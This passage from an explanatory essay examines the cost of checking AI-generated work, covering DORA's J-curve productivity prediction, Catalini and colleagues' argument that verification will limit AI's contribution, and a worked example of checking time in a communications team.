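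A team that follows this advice may find that the easy tasks, such as writing headlines, never took much of its time. Fahn and Li also warn that firms may shift towards work that is easy to specify and check, and that jobs may become narrower and duller. They would prefer firms to decide what counts as correct before anyone starts drafting, and to promote people for catching subtle errors. For a press release, a firm could first agree on the facts and the wording of the forecast, so that the reviewer can check the draft against them.

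### Whether the cost will shrink

Optimists expect better models and tools to make checking easier. Baolin and Harvey think the trade-off between speed and quality will probably shrink as AI gets better at writing and verifying code. They work with DORA, Google's research group on software delivery, which has set out this view in more detail.

In Google's report on the returns from AI-assisted software development, DORA predicts that productivity at most organisations will follow a J-shaped curve, falling when they adopt AI and later rising above its starting point. DORA gives three reasons for the dip: people have to learn the tools, they spend time checking the output (a "verification tax"), and later steps such as testing have to adapt to more code. In its sample calculation, 500 technical staff costing $176,000 each lose 15% of their productivity for three months. This loss comes to $3.3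 million, but the company still earns a 39% return in the first year.

The 15% and the three months are inputs to a calculator, not measurements. DORA says the depth and length of the dip are unpredictable, and InfoQ (2026) quotes its advice to treat the results as a "high-uncertainty estimate". The prediction is also hard to disprove, since a company that is still losing time after a year may be in a long dip. Google sells AI services and benefits when customers are patient.

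DORA lists the verification tax as a cause of the temporary dip in the curve, but also among the indirect and ongoing costs of using AI. The second description seems more accurate, because people still have to check every new draft after they have learned the tool.

Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become the main limit on what AI can contribute. In their model, the cost of producing work falls as computing power grows, while the cost of checking it depends on human time and experience. Companies can therefore produce increasingly more than they can check, and competition pushes them to use the unchecked work anyway. They then have to check only samples of the work and prioritize what most needs checking.

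They expect checking to take the most work where results take longest to appear. A wrong date in a newsletter is noticed within a day, but a company may not know for a year whether its apology to customers was wise. They argue that using AI to check AI makes this worse, because shared blind spots create false confidence. Results from Hossain and colleagues give that argument some support.

The rest is mostly theory. Catalini and colleagues do not measure how the cost of checking has changed, and they assume that human limits will keep it high. But some checks no longer need much human time, as the fall in dead links shows. Catalini and colleagues also accept that better tools could help, particularly tools that condense an AI's work into something an expert can review quickly. They disagree with the optimists mainly about whether such tools can keep up with production.

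Both sides could be right about a communications department, because the time spent on each check can fall while the total rises. Suppose a team publishes ten releases a month and spends 45 minutes checking each, or seven and a half hours in total. If better tools cut each check to 15 minutes, but faster drafting leads the team to publish 40 releases a month, checking takes ten hours.

The supply of good checkers may also shrink. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, and argue that beginners who never do routine work will not gain the experience to check it later. The press officer who notices that a Northfield release leaves out the French plant closure probably learned to spot such omissions by writing releases. A company that gives all its first drafts to AI may need another way to teach this skill.
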